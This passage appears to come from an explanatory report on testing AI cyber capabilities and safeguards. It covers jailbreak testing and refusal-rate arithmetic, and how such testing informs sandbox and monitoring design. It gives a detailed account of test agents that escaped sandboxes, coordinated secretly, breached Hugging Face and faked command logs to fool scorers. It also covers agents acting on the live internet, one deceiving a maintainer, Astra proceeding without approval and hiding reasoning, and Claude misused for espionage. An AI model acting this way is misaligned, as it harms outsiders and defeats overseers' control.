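| Automated search | Over 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips | Far more attempts than people could make |
| Four private firms | More than a month, from 3 June 2026, and a view of the filters' decisions | Their own methods, which many had developed over several launches |
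| AISI | A similar view, plus the exact wording of the rules | Several rounds of attacks, with repairs by OpenAI in between |

The automated search for jailbreaks used as much computing as one Nvidia A100 chip does in about 80 years. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from the search on CyberGym. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and tried again, and the success rate fell to 0%.

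The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% shows how much blocking helped against this attack, which a test with blocking off could not have measured. The 0% in the retest is good evidence that the repair worked on this attack. But a retest can miss an attack that rarely succeeds, and this one provides little evidence about other attacks.

The private firms combined human experts with automated tools. Unlike outsiders, they could see how the slower filter reasoned and how each filter had labelled a message. With this information, a tester can find in days a weak point that might otherwise take weeks to find. OpenAI values its long relationships with these firms because they don't have to learn its safeguards from scratch for every model. But familiarity can also be a drawback, as it is for an internal red team. OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything the firms found before it launched the model.

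AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing. Some got the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. AISI often developed these jailbreaks in hours, and they didn't appear to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expected that more testing would reveal similar ones.

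AISI's results matter more for judging the safeguards as a whole. The automated search, which used huge amounts of computing, and the team of experts found different weaknesses, so passing the search did not guarantee that the safeguards would hold against people. But "within hours" applies to skilled testers with inside information, who would probably have needed longer with an ordinary account. There are many more real attackers, though, and they don't have to finish before a launch date.

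### Reproduction, repair and retest

When a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer first has to reproduce it. Repeating the attack shows how often it works and which safeguards failed. For example, if the model complied and the filter did not flag the answer, both may need repair. The developer can then retrain the model, adjust the filters or rewrite the rules that the filters apply.

The easiest repair is to block the reported wording, but similar attacks may still work, much as removing one employee's old permissions at Tarn Payments could leave other employees with theirs. A useful retest therefore includes the original attack, new variations of it, and the usual harmless requests. AISI expects similar jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 dealt better with the reported attacks than with the weaknesses that made them possible.

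Old attacks can start to work again when a developer changes the model, so OpenAI tried the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra. It also ran new rounds of automated attacks, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI keeps testing after release and has a team on call at all hours to respond to new jailbreaks.

Rival developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests, including jailbreak tests, on models the other had already released. A rival has relevant experience and no reason to make the model look safer than it is, although it may have a reason to make it look worse. Tests on a released model come too late to delay its release, but the developer can use the results when preparing the next one.

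### What does a 91.5% refusal rate mean?

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI reports the difference as an improvement in the model's own refusals, so it probably doesn't include the effect of the filters. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests or explain how OpenAI chose the attacks. If OpenAI collected attacks that had worked on Sol or its predecessors, Sol was bound to do badly, and the gap would overstate how well Astra resists attacks nobody has tried yet.

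Astra helped with the other 8.5%. If an attacker made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59, or 59%

For Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. An attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed once against Astra, and between two and three against Sol. Astra's resistance would be a large improvement over Sol's if each attempt were expensive, but it wouldn't stop someone who can keep trying for free.

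Real attempts aren't independent. If the outcome depended entirely on the request, with 8.5% of requests always getting through and the others never, repeating one request ten times would leave the chance of success at 8.5%. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than a calculation that assumes independence suggests. If the chance of success rose by two percentage points after each refusal, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 86%. Someone who already has a working universal jailbreak may need only one attempt.

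The 8.5% also doesn't describe ordinary use. Testers choose attacks that are hard to resist, while most users never attempt a jailbreak and many criminals are less skilled than the testers. OpenAI gave Sol a safety score of 0.981 out of 1 on cyber conversations from real use, but Sol refused only 59% in the jailbreak tests. An easy test can also fail to show progress. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored about the same as the GPT-5.6 models on cyber conversations of this kind, but that both did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attacker budget in the multi-turn jailbreak tests.

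#### Adding the filters

The filters lower the attacker's chances further. In a difficult test, the GPT-5.6 filters caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity and missed 19.4%. If the chance of a miss did not depend on what the model did, Sol's 41% rate of harmful help would fall to about 8% for the whole system (0.41 × 0.194). With the same filters, Astra's rate would be about 1.6%, giving an attacker about a 15% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

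These are only illustrations, because the rates come from different tests, and safeguards can fail together. An attack that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from a filter. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the filters. Testers have to send the same attacks through the whole system to find out how often safeguards fail together.

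OpenAI also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This number alone doesn't show that the safeguards are harder to defeat, because a filter can also block more by acting on weaker signs of harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the blocking affects honest users too, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

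#### Adding account monitoring

The simple calculation assumes that the attacker can always try again. With account monitoring, every failed attempt also carries a risk. Suppose that each refusal leads to a 20% chance that the developer closes the account before the next attempt. The chance that Astra refuses and the account survives is 0.915 × 0.8, or 0.732. The chance of success within ten attempts becomes:

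0.085 × (1 + 0.732 + 0.732^2 + … + 0.732^9) ≈ 0.30, or 30%

An attacker gains little from more attempts on the same account, since even unlimited attempts would raise the chance of success only to 32%. Opening new accounts helps much more, and with three accounts and up to ten attempts on each, the chance rises to 66%. Identity checks and limits on new accounts can therefore matter as much as raising the refusal rate by a few percentage points.

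OpenAI can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from Astra accounts it considers higher risk, without closing them. An attacker whose first requests look suspicious is then less likely to succeed with later ones. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of these users to cover more context, because an attacker can split a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless separately.

Thousands of shops use Marlow's assistant through Marlow's one account with the developer. OpenAI lets companies in this position attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that it can act against one shop without cutting off the others. Without the identifier, an attacker could hide among Marlow's customers or get Marlow's whole account restricted.

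### GPT-6.2 and the cost of more refusals

A newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in early tests, both resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that it then changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. He judges that this "partly mitigated" the problem.

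A model's refusal boundary determines which requests it refuses when the user asks plainly. Jailbreak resistance is how hard it is to push the model past that boundary. If the developer makes the model refuse more dual-use requests, an attacker has to push it further to get the most dangerous help. But each jailbreak technique may work as well as before, and honest users lose help with the newly refused requests. Infobae reports that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work and that OpenAI acknowledges the limits on legitimate research into software flaws. At launch, OpenAI planned to reduce cyber refusals only for customers separately approved for Daybreak Red.

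A successful jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra would also be more useful to an attacker than one of GPT-6 Astra. In an internal test on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The expected harm could therefore rise even if the refusal rate stayed the same.

The same model became much harder to attack in another way. A competitor may try to extract a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, and use it to train a model without the same safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks of this kind succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Testers therefore can't infer a model's resistance to one kind of attack from its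 resistance to another, and a developer that calls a model "more robust" should specify which kind of attack it now resists better.

### Better measures than a refusal percentage

Time to the first universal jailbreak is closer to what an attacker cares about. It means little unless it is reported with the testers' skill, their access and the safeguards in place. One team may also get lucky, so several should try separately. If none succeeds in 200 hours of work, the result is "more than 200 hours", just as an undetected intrusion gives only a minimum time to detection.

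To measure breadth, testers need to try a new jailbreak on requests they didn't use while developing it. A jailbreak that works on 70 of 80 such requests is a much bigger problem than one that works on three. Testers can measure severity by what the attacker gets. A general explanation may be in textbooks, while a working exploit for a power company's software could do immediate damage. OpenAI's comparison of Sol's CyberGym scores with and without the jailbreak is useful for measuring severity.

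Testers should also record when monitoring would have led to their account being closed, and how long the developer took to fix the weakness. A jailbreak that takes an expert 40 hours, gets the account closed on most attempts and stops working within a day would be of little use to most criminals. A 99% refusal rate in last month's test is not reassuring if a jailbreak takes two hours, works on every request and keeps working for a month.

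In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating system. Such a system would allow comparisons between companies if they also agreed on how much time and inside information testers get. Otherwise, a company could improve its rating by telling its testers less. The refusal percentage would still be useful for comparing versions of one model on the same attacks, as long as the developer keeps some attacks out of training.

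## How do testers keep an attacking model within the limits of the test?

A human tester who finds a way from Tarn Payments' network into a supplier's has good reasons to stop, because the rules of engagement forbid going further and the tester could go to prison. A model in a capability test has instructions to attack, often has its filters switched off, and faces no such penalty. Its training may lead it to respect limits, but testers can't assume that it will. They have to build the limits into the test environment and check that they hold, because such limits can fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

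### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to recover a hidden string. OpenAI wanted to measure the full skill of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI meant the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages.

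The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They also reached the internet. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

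One agent found and shared 14 Hugging Face users' access keys that were already exposed on the internet. On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems. In under 13 hours, they went from one foothold to administrator-level access in several parts of the network. OpenAI reports in its technical account that they ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system. During the intrusion, they used a stranger's account and a computer that another company's customer was renting.

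Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Most agents on the message board had tasks they couldn't solve. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without exploiting anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each string. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool this scorer, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated strings on the first day and received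 full marks.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent hesitates because its instructions don't cover Hugging Face, then continues when another agent posts a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. At Tarn, such a message from a fellow tester would not have authorised the attack. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But METR counted 533 agents on the board around the start of the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in.

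Even a tiny failure rate per agent can make an escape likely when many agents are running. If a developer runs 20,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. If the agents can communicate, one that gets out may be able to help the others escape.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. It cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had also gone to the police. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew the attacker was an AI agent and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but didn't know which model was responsible. On 17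 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own network. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its part in the incident the next day.

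Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the shared software service crashed, responders found that agents had taken it over. The responders rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

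The people leading the July response didn't understand what the message board meant, although colleagues had seen one in May. CISA's red team found the same failure to share information at the federal agency.

Even on 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a group of research computers.

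The records are not entirely trustworthy. METR found that at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had secretly run another. The fakes it found were small trials, and the agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two organisations mean different logs.

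METR's investigation has limits too. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. Because there was so much text to read, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and it says it can't rule out that Sol gave a misleading picture. Still, METR had the agents' unedited reasoning, which outside investigators rarely get.

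### Which safeguards need to be off?

OpenAI had disabled the filters that block cyberattacks, as a capability test requires. But the test also lacked several protections that could have been used without blocking the assigned task. OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning covered much of its other work but not these evaluations. The agents also ran without the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products to keep models within bounds, and no second model reviewed risky actions.

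In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that using the software and instructions from its products could reduce a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Testers would still have to check that the same instructions don't make the model worse at the assigned tasks. If they don't, a developer can measure the model's full skill while keeping control over where the model uses it.

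After the incident, OpenAI began putting risky workloads behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that a model can't get out if only one control fails. It now requires reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

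OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they might not detect a different one as early. An alert also achieves little if the people who receive it let the test continue, as they did on 27 June, so the 30-minute rule is probably the more important change.

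### Tests that touched the real internet

Anthropic has had similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents at both companies broke out of sandboxes during tests, reached the open internet and acted maliciously there to achieve their objectives.

A tester could also leave a model's internet access on by mistake, which is in some ways more worrying than an escape. OpenAI's agents had to find several unknown flaws to get out, but a model that already has access needs no special skill to leave the test, and it may have no way to tell a real company from a simulated one.

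AISI, by contrast, chose to give its models internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with some safety filters disabled. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get its code past the person who maintains a piece of shared software, but the maintainer rejected it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI's technical report,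 which Willison (2026) quotes, says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real harm.

Models left the permitted area in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the models differed widely. Sol's two actions came from a single run, and Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine runs. The remaining five models never left the permitted area. If AISI had divided the runs equally among the seven models, Mythos 5 would have left it in about half of its runs.

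The instructions may have contributed. OpenAI explains that AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but included no rules for using the internet. Both of Sol's actions were attempts to get into the simulated network, which was its assigned goal, but it made them outside the limits of the test. A human tester would probably have understood that permission to download tools doesn't include permission to approach strangers, but AISI can't rely on a model to infer this.

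CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. General network monitoring picked up the transfers, so their detection doesn't show that anyone was following the agents' actions in real time.

### Is Astra better at staying in scope?

These incidents were accidents, so they can't show precisely how likely a model is to leave the permitted area. Testers have since studied this deliberately, and their results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seem to conflict.

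OpenAI built its test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It placed the model in a simulated environment with honeypots, which are tempting targets in the surrounding systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without the safeguards that would normally block such attempts.

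Outside testers saw Astra behave less well. Astra's system card describes independent tests in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks against people who maintain open-source software, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the software-security company Socket. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the target relies on, such as a software component, instead of attacking the target directly. Astra also created fake identities, and sometimes it asked for permission, got no human approval and went ahead anyway. Socket thinks these findings undercut OpenAI's description of the model as much better behaved.

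Both results can be right, because the tests tempted the model in different ways. OpenAI designed the honeypots after the Hugging Face incident, while training Astra to respect explicit security restrictions. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of shortcut without learning a general rule against involving outsiders. When it asked for permission first, it evidently had some idea that it needed approval.

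A model might also behave well because it recognises a honeypot. There is no direct evidence that Astra did, but OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra's written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of why it left the honeypots alone.

OpenAI's result of zero is also hard to interpret without a sample size. If it came from 100 tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. Even a far lower rate can cause a lot of trouble, as the earlier calculation with 20,000 agents shows.

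OpenAI has other evidence that Astra usually behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. In another test, Astra never tried to get round a reviewing model's refusal of a risky action. So Astra may well be safer than Sol in everyday work but more dangerous to leave unsupervised in an attack test, because it is the more skilled attacker and could do more damage if it left the permitted area.

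### Rules of engagement for a model

The written limits of a human exercise have close equivalents in a model test. The table shows which of these equivalents were in place in the two best-documented incidents.

| Rule | Counterpart in a model test | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | AISI's 122 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised targets | Instructions that name targets and permitted methods | Present: one flaw in one program | Incomplete: no rules for using the internet |
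| Network isolation | Technical barriers around the test | Present, but agents broke through | Left open on purpose |
| Live supervision | People or monitors who follow actions and reasoning | Missing for reasoning; security alerts only | Network monitoring raised the alarm |
| Stopping conditions | Events that automatically end or pause a run | Left to the staff on call | Contained within about an hour of detection |
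| Notice to affected parties | A quick way to find and warn anyone the model reaches | Hugging Face learned the source nine days after its servers first ran the agents' commands | The maintainer dealt with the agent before AISI detected the incident or afterwards; no advance consent covered the contact |

Anthropic's tests also failed at isolation, since its agents reached the open internet.

Instructions are the easiest of these limits to set, and the weakest. If a developer tests a model on a copy of Marlow's network, the instructions could list the machines it may attack, and let it read public web pages and download tools, but forbid it to log in anywhere else, upload anything or contact anyone. This would remove the ambiguity in AISI's prompt. It wouldn't have stopped the agents in OpenAI's test, because the rule was already clear to them and they put great effort into getting round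 it.

Isolation therefore has to work even when the model ignores its instructions. Before every run, a harmless program inside the sandbox could try to reach an outside address, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. This check takes seconds and would catch many configuration mistakes, but not unknown flaws. A red team can look for those by attacking the sandbox before the test. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to do this regularly.

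Isolation makes a test less realistic, which is why AISI had allowed internet access. Testers can restore some realism with stored copies of web pages and simulated outsiders, as in the supply-chain tests. The model may still miss a tool that a real attacker would have found, so its score may be too low. For a model as capable as Astra, a low score is better than another break-in.

Supervisors need to collect records outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter them. They should watch the agent's network traffic and actions as well as its reasoning, particularly for models whose reasoning has become less informative. Nobody can read everything by hand when thousands of agents run at once, so testers have to use automated monitors and start no more agents than those monitors can cover.

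Stopping conditions should be as definite as Tarn's. A model test could pause every run as soon as one agent contacts an unlisted address or finds a way to message another agent. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped its tests in May. The agent should also be able to stop by reporting that a task seems impossible, and get credit when it is right, so that it has less reason to look for an answer elsewhere. Deleting the 198 unsolved tasks would be a poor substitute, because a better model might solve some of them.

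Testers can make themselves easy to find by sending all test traffic through addresses labelled with their name and an emergency number. They can't warn everyone on the internet in advance, the way Tarn's lawyer warned the landlord and the police. An agent can evade this measure by sending traffic from a computer it has taken over, so testers also need the other limits. But if OpenAI's addresses had been labelled this way, Hugging Face could have telephoned OpenAI instead of investigating an unknown attacker, as long as the agents' traffic still came from those addresses.

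## What do the tests say about real attacks?

Most capability tests measure what a model can do alone on computers that nobody is defending. Marlow's director would also want to know how much a model adds to what a person can already do, and how much an attacker with a model gains against an organisation that actively defends itself. These can differ widely. A model might solve every puzzle by itself but add nothing for an expert who could have solved them anyway. It might also turn a beginner into a competent intruder on neglected networks, but the defenders who stopped CISA's phishing at the water utility might still catch that beginner within minutes.

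### The argument that the tests miss the risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two Cisco researchers, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a capability score can't show how dangerous a model is. They start from ordinary risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability test identifies the hazard but provides only part of what is needed to estimate its frequency, because criminals won't use a tool just because it works. They adopt it if it saves them money, lets them attack more victims at once, needs little skill or helps them avoid detection. The damage then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

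Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in 2023, although many people had expected a surge after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because language models write fluent emails. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never what limited criminals. They concede that criminals may just be slow to adopt the models. Counts of attacks also don't measure whether each email became more convincing.

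Lukošiūtė and Swanda then tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask an assistant, worded to hide their purpose. The models answered at least 90% of the questions and got between 33% and 55% right. Despite these results, they rated the risk as moderate, because the user had to know what to ask and the answers only sped up known techniques. The rating was their own judgement, as they hadn't measured how often attackers used the models or how much harm resulted.

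One objection is that nobody can predict which skill will matter to criminals, so testers should measure many skills and treat the scores as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers have to choose what to study. In 2025, an attacker who wanted an autonomous agent usually had to build a scaffold, which took great skill. They say they would raise their own estimate if that stopped being an obstacle, because they would expect more attackers to use agents.

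### RAND's trial with people

An uplift study directly tests how much a model adds to a person's abilities. AISI commissioned one from RAND, a research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use AI, and the rest could not. They included novices and more technical people, some with a background in security.

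Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of capture-the-flag questions leading to a complete attack. The questions covered network operations, taking over an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws. The AI group used leading models of the time as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

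AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people finished a chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so a moderate benefit couldn't have shown up on those chains.

The models may have helped even though the result wasn't statistically significant. Suppose 38% of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 20% of 40 novices without it. The difference is 18 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 37 points, so the result is consistent with no benefit or a very large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, RAND would need nearly 100 novices in each group.

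The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give beginners enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Because this comparison excludes everyone who failed, it would understate the time AI saved if AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up.

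The models' safeguards were evidently on, because half of the participants with AI had a request refused. Of those participants, 40% needed at least three more messages to get help. The trial therefore measured what an ordinary user could get from a public chatbot.

### The same challenges, without the people

RAND repeated the challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software for programmers, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that by April 2026, anyone who could install Claude Code could carry out attacks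 that nearly all of their human participants had failed to complete.

Both studies can be right, because the models in the follow-up were newer and the person had much less to do. A novice with a chatbot has to understand the advice, type the commands, notice what went wrong and describe it well enough to get better advice. The novice can fail at any of these steps even if the chatbot's advice is good. Claude Code runs the commands and reads the results itself. Running the chatbots' models as agents on the same challenges would show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software.

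An agent adds to a novice's abilities nearly everything it can do alone, because the novice couldn't have begun the attack without it. An expert gains less on any one attack but may be able to run twenty at once, and a trial that counts completed challenges wouldn't measure the extra attacks.

The follow-up is weaker evidence about novices than its title suggests, because RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves. They knew every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise when a program had merely got stuck. A second randomised trial, in which real beginners used Claude Code, would test the claim directly. In one case an agent also used progress that a different model had made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly cleaned up after an attack, but it also means the agent had an easier start than the human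 participants.

The targets in both studies were passive. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also point out that tests of offence alone ignore the help that defenders get from AI. Tests with active defenders would cost more, and the scores would depend on how good the defenders were.

### One hundred attempts by the same model

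An agent that solves a challenge once may not solve it reliably. Most studies of AI attackers run each model between one and ten times. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target*, Erdem (2026) ran each of four models 100 times against the same server, with the same instructions and scaffold. The server was deliberately weak, with a flawed practice web shop, a remote login with an easy password and a file store open to anyone.

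| Model | All three services | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 2 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 36 | 18 | 21 |

A tester who ran each model once would have had only a 42% chance of seeing GPT-4o-mini succeed fully and Qwen fall short (0.56 × 0.75), with an 11% chance of the opposite result and a 47% chance of a tie. If the tester ran Qwen five times, there would still be about a 24% chance that none of the runs fully succeeded.

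The models also failed in different ways. In 52 runs, Qwen declared the attack finished before it had got into all three services. GPT-4o-mini ran out of its 25 permitted steps in 23 runs. An overload at Anthropic cut 39 of Claude's runs short, and Claude got into all three services in every other run. An earlier draft of the study counted these interruptions as safety refusals, which gave Claude a 42% refusal rate. Erdem found the mistake by reading the full logs.

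None of the models kept refusing. The instructions described the task as an authorised penetration test, and the scaffold repeated that claim once if a model declined at the start. Erdem didn't test the models without the claim, so the study can't show how much it affected their willingness to comply.

An unreliable tool is still useful to a criminal if failed attempts have little consequence. A model that succeeds fully in a quarter of its attempts would still take over about 250 of 1,000 servers as weak as this one. Defenders can't count on seeing the same attack twice, since GPT-4o-mini went through the attack stages in 98 different orders across 100 runs. They also have little time, because the first successful break-in typically came 15 to 30 seconds after the start.

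These success rates are poor estimates of how often attacks on a real company would succeed. The target was very easy, the instructions named suitable tools, and the scaffold pushed models to continue when they got stuck. All four models were also old or small by May 2026, when Erdem's study appeared. Through an oversight, Claude ran with a setting that made its choices more random than those of the other three, so the variety in its choices isn't comparable with theirs. These limitations don't affect the study's lesson about repeated runs.

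### Recorded misuse in 2025

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware called LameHug, which experts link to the Russian hacking group APT28. The program contained task descriptions in ordinary language and sent them to a larger relative of Erdem's Qwen model, which wrote the commands. Since the harmful commands weren't in the program, scanning the file wouldn't reveal them. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE called the operation "fairly primitive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. People had scripted every decision, and the model did only the low-level work.

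Anthropic described a much larger role for a model that November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. By Anthropic's account, the group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them, with Claude doing 80% to 90% of the work. Claude explored networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets, built the scaffold and made a handful of important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in.

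The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Scoring in a capture-the-flag task catches such mistakes automatically, because a false answer earns no points, but a real attacker has to spend time checking for them and may set off an alarm by trying a wrong password.

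Security researchers doubted parts of the account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders or verify the account. It is also unclear what the 80% to 90% figure measures. If it counts actions, an agent that sends thousands of requests will account for nearly all of them, however much the human decisions matter. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The company had full access to the operators' conversations with Claude, so it could see what the model did, but it was also reporting on its own product.

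### ARTEX

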